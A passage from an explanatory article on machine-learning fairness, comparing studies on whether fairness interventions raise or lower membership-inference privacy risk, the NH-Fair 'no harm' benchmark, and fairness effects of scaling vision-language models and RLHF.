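|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 11% | 71% |
| 10 points | 50% | 11% | 78% |
| 1 point | 54% | 11% | 81% |
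| 0.1 points | 54% | 12% | 82% |

The constraint required the tree to do better on this subgroup's training records, and the tree did so mostly by memorising them, which reduced the subgroup's privacy. Accuracy on those records rose by 11 points, but accuracy on new people from the same subgroup rose by only 1 point.

Chang and Shokri call such subgroups "unprivileged", referring to the model's accuracy, not to social disadvantage. The subgroup here is students with the negative outcome in the larger racial group, which made up 84% of the data. For students with the same outcome in the smaller group, attack accuracy rose by only 2 points, from 73% to 75%.

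The training procedures for the ordinary and constrained trees also differ in more than the constraint. In the version of the law school data that compares men and women, the ordinary tree had a training gap of 3.5 points, already within the 10-point limit. Training under that limit should have changed nothing, but it raised training accuracy from 95.9% to 97.6% and widened the gap to 9.7 points. Comparing only the constrained trees avoids this problem. Tightening the limit from 10 points to 0.1 raised attack accuracy from 78% to 82%, a smaller increase than the full 11 points.

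The fairness constraint raised attack accuracy on the subgroup more when the model had greater capacity to memorise. The increase was from 56% to 58% for decision trees limited to five levels, and from 87% to 96% for trees with fifteen levels.

The definition of fairness mattered too. In an experiment with a neural network and synthetic data, equalized odds raised attack accuracy on the worst-served subgroup from 61% to 68%, while equal opportunity left it at 61%. Everyone in that subgroup had a negative label, and equal opportunity does not constrain predictions for people with negative labels. Adjusting the predictions after training lowered attack accuracy from 64% to 55%, but that method achieved fairness by making the model worse for the comparison subgroup, where training accuracy fell from 86% to 48%.

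*Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022) says there is "strong" experimental and theoretical evidence that individual privacy and group fairness are incompatible. The theory it cites shows that in some cases a model cannot both satisfy a fairness constraint exactly and guarantee differential privacy, which limits any one record's influence by adding randomness during training. That result does not show whether approximate fairness makes real attacks more successful.

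### Why later studies found the opposite

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, found that fairness methods made membership inference harder. They trained small image networks to recognise smiles in CelebA photographs, with 90% of the training images from one sex. Their main fairness method, which blends training images from different groups, cut the equalized-odds gap from 21.7 to 5.6 points and raised accuracy from 87.6% to 90.5%, while attack accuracy fell from 59.8% to 53.2%. Resampling, reweighting, fairness constraints and adversarial methods also lowered attack accuracy. *When Fairness Meets Privacy* (2023), an earlier version of this work, also reported a fall in attack accuracy across more than 160 models.

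Several differences between the studies help explain why their results disagree. Deep decision trees can isolate a handful of people and memorise their labels. The fair image networks became less confident about most of their training images, which made those images harder to distinguish from new ones. Blending images is also a standard way to reduce overfitting, so part of the improvement may have little to do with fairness. On FairFace, another collection of faces, attack accuracy fell only from 63.6% to 63.3%.

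The studies also measured risk for different people. Tian and colleagues used one attack for everybody and reported its overall success, which can hide a large increase in a small subgroup. In the law school data, Chang and Shokri's constraint raised attack accuracy by 11 points in the worst-served subgroup, but by only about 1 point on average when the subgroups are weighted by size. Averaging cannot explain why risk fell by more than 6 points in the smile experiment, but some small group there could still have become more exposed.

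*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* tested these explanations more directly, with five fairness methods, three types of model and three attacks. One of the methods was the constrained training that Chang and Shokri used. In random forests, which combine many decision trees, it generally reduced membership risk more than the other methods did, but it performed poorly on single trees and neural networks.

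Whichever method the researchers used, the smallest subgroups were the most exposed. In their theoretical explanation, removing one person's record changes the model's predictions for that person by an amount roughly proportional to 1/n, where n is the size of the person's subgroup. Removing a record from a subgroup of 50 would then change those predictions about 20 times as much as removing one from a subgroup of 1,000. The derivation assumes that the model learns about each group mainly from that group's own records. Under this theory, reweighting could either increase or reduce the exposure of small groups, because it multiplies the influence of their records but may also improve the model's fit to them, which makes individual records less conspicuous.

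The measured effect of a fairness method also depends on how well the original model was trained. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) examined a leading attack, which trains many similar models with and without a given record and checks which set the target model resembles. The paper found that the attack loses much of its advantage when developers take standard steps against overfitting, which do not reduce accuracy. A fairness method can therefore increase or reduce leakage a great deal in a study that starts from a badly overfitted model, but might show little effect in one that starts from a well-trained model.

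Balanced tests, in which half the images come from the training set, also overstate how reliable this attack would be for a realistic attacker. In the smile experiment, it correctly identified 0.6% of the ordinary network's training images and wrongly flagged 0.1% of other images. If half the images an attacker checks are training images, 86% of the flagged ones are too. If only 1% are training images, the figure falls to 6%. For the fair network, where the attack identified 0.2% of training images, the figure in the 1% case would be 2%. The fairness method gave a small improvement against an attack that was already weak.

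An attacker who sees predictions from both the ordinary model and the fair one can infer more than an attacker who sees only one set. Tian and colleagues found that fairness training shifts scores in different directions for majority and minority members of the training set, so the shift gives the attacker information. With both sets of predictions, membership attacks on the smile networks were 60.6% accurate, slightly more than with the ordinary network's alone. Attempts to guess a person's sex were 75.2% accurate, compared with 56.5% from the ordinary network's predictions and 47.5% from the fair one's. An attacker could obtain both sets when a company corrects a biased service that outsiders have already queried. But any second model gives an attacker more information, so isolating the effect of fairness would require comparing this attacker with one who sees two ordinary models.

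Strengthening a fairness intervention can raise or lower privacy risk. In Chang and Shokri's decision trees, tighter fairness constraints increased the risk. In the networks trained to detect smiles, fairer models resisted ordinary attacks better, but they also differed more from the original model, which made attacks easier for someone who had seen both models.

### Fairness without harm

A fairness intervention can close a gap between groups by helping the worse-served group or by hurting the better-served one. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* introduces NH-Fair, a benchmark that separates these cases. Its "no harm" condition requires every group to do at least as well as under ordinary training. The benchmark compares 13 alternatives with a carefully tuned ordinary model on seven image data sets. The tuning matters because fairness papers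 often compare a new method with a poorly trained baseline, and the choice of optimiser (the algorithm that updates a model's weights) can change that gap.

Most fairness methods did not reliably beat the tuned model. RandAugment, which randomly distorts training images and was not designed for fairness, did best by the no-harm standard. It improved results for both groups on all seven data sets. GapReg, which adds a penalty for differences between groups, did not improve results for both groups on any data set, and it made results worse for both on five.

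However, the conclusion depends on the metric. The table shows results for recognising wavy hair in CelebA photographs, with men and women as the groups. In the last two columns, a score of 100 means equal rates. MCDP is another penalty method. LLaVA is a general vision-language model that answers questions about pictures and was not trained for this task.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy gap | Equalized-odds score | Demographic-parity score |
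|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.6% | 6.8 points | 81.9 | 67.2 |
| RandAugment | 86.7% | 6.8 points | 81.7 | 67.4 |
| GapReg | 85.6% | 5.9 points | 93.9 | 75.9 |
| MCDP | 80.3% | 7.5 points | 89.6 | 93.1 |
| LLaVA (34 billion parameters) | 44.8% | 20.8 points | 97.4 | 91.9 |

LLaVA has the best equalized-odds score, the lowest accuracy and by far the largest accuracy gap. One would expect this if it gave the same answer for nearly every picture. It would then nearly satisfy equalized odds, but its accuracy would still differ between the sexes because wavy hair is more common among women. MCDP comes close to demographic parity but lowers accuracy and slightly widens the accuracy gap.

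RandAugment satisfied the no-harm condition because both groups gained accuracy, but the better-served group often gained more. As a result, the accuracy gap widened on five of the seven data sets, though usually by less than 1 point.

Differential privacy can shrink fairness gaps by making a model perform badly for every group. In one test on bank marketing data, *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* found that adding privacy noise to a random forest reduced the success of membership attacks to close to chance. The noise also cut accuracy for customers with the positive label by 43 percentage points in one age group and 55 in the other, to below 5% in both. The paper warns that fairness metrics often improved under this noise because performance fell across groups. Measuring only privacy and the fairness gap would therefore make the two properties appear to reinforce each other.

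The choice of data can create the same impression. In NH-Fair, 10 of the 13 methods improved both accuracy and the equalized-odds score on Waterbirds, where the background is spuriously correlated with the label, but none did on the CelebA task. The Waterbirds test images are evenly split between land and water backgrounds, unlike the training images, so a model that stops relying on background becomes both fairer and more accurate. The earlier proofs predict a benefit under this kind of shift. The NH-Fair paper recommends caution with such data sets because gaps between social groups seem harder to remove.

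These comparisons can show that an intervention improved two properties together on a particular data set, but not that one improvement caused the other. RandAugment, for instance, may help both groups by reducing overfitting. To show that fairness was responsible, researchers would need to vary the strength of a fairness requirement while keeping the rest of training the same, and check that accuracy had not collapsed.

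### Vision-language and language models

Developers of large general-purpose models seldom constrain group rates. They more often fine-tune the model on selected examples, train it on people's preferences between answers, or add instructions to its prompt. Their goal is often different too, such as reducing stereotypes in the model's answers.

NH-Fair tested whether greater size and more varied training data make vision-language models fair without a fairness intervention. Increasing size improved average accuracy more reliably than fairness. As LLaVA grew from 7 to 34 billion parameters, its average accuracy rose from 68.2% to 70.8%, but its average accuracy gap nearly doubled, from 3.9 to 7.3 points. For Google's Gemma 3, the gap fell from 10.5 points at 4 billion parameters to 2.1 at 12 billion, then rose to 3.2 at 27 billion. Switching model families usually changed the gap more than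 increasing size did. The study compared existing models, which differ in many ways besides fairness.

The benchmark also includes two fairness treatments for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions, and both can be compared directly with untreated CLIP. FairerCLIP had little effect. SFID improved the equalized-odds score on the wavy-hair task from 83.7 to 95.7 but lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 72.1%. It did not improve fairness when the task was to classify ethnicity in FairFace, with men and women as the groups. The equalized-odds score stayed the same, the accuracy gap widened from 0.3 to 2.4 points, and accuracy fell from 57.4% to 52.7%.

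Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, measured toxicity, stereotypical bias, machine ethics, truthfulness and privacy in language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer. Training on general-purpose preference data did not automatically make the models more trustworthy on these measures, and it often made them less so. Li and colleagues also estimated how much individual training examples influenced each result, which could help developers find the data responsible when one property improves and another gets worse.

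General preference data, though, are not designed to reduce bias, so the study cannot show how successfully reducing bias affects a model's other properties. A lower bias score on one set of questions also doesn't show that the improvement is robust, because the model may have learned to avoid particular phrases. A direct test would give the treated and untreated models the same questions in their original form, then reworded, translated and surrounded by hostile instructions. If the treated model's advantage shrank from 20 points to 2 when the questions were reworded, the improvement would be fragile, even though the treated model would still be less biased.
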